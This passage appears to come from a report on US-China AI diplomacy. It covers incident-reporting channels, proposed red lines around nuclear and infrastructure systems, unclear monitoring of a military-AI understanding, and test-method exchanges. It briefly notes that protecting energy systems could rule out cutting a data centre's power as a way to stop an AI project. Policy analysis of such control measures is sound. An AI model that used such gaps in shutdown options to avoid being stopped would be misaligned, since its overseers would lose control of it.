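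Even the incident channel would take a good deal of work to set up. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The channel might also go unused in a crisis. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls on an existing military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that they wait for the leadership to settle on a response, which can take days.

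The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two further sets of recommendations, produced in September by a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines around nuclear systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. They would restrict how states use AI but leave them free to build it and protect their projects. Jiang's protection for energy systems might even rule out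 cutting off a data centre's power, one of the less violent ways of stopping it.

Neither government has said publicly how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Neither seems to have published a result. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

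In the reported statements from Washington and Shenzhen, neither government offers to leave an AI project unprotected or to let the other inspect one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the closest proposal, Bessent's plan to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. This could help each side judge how dangerous its own systems are, but it would not show what the other was building or how well it had protected the site. American AI projects are still exposed to Chinese spies and saboteurs, but only because their security is weak, and the companies' security experts are trying to fix that.
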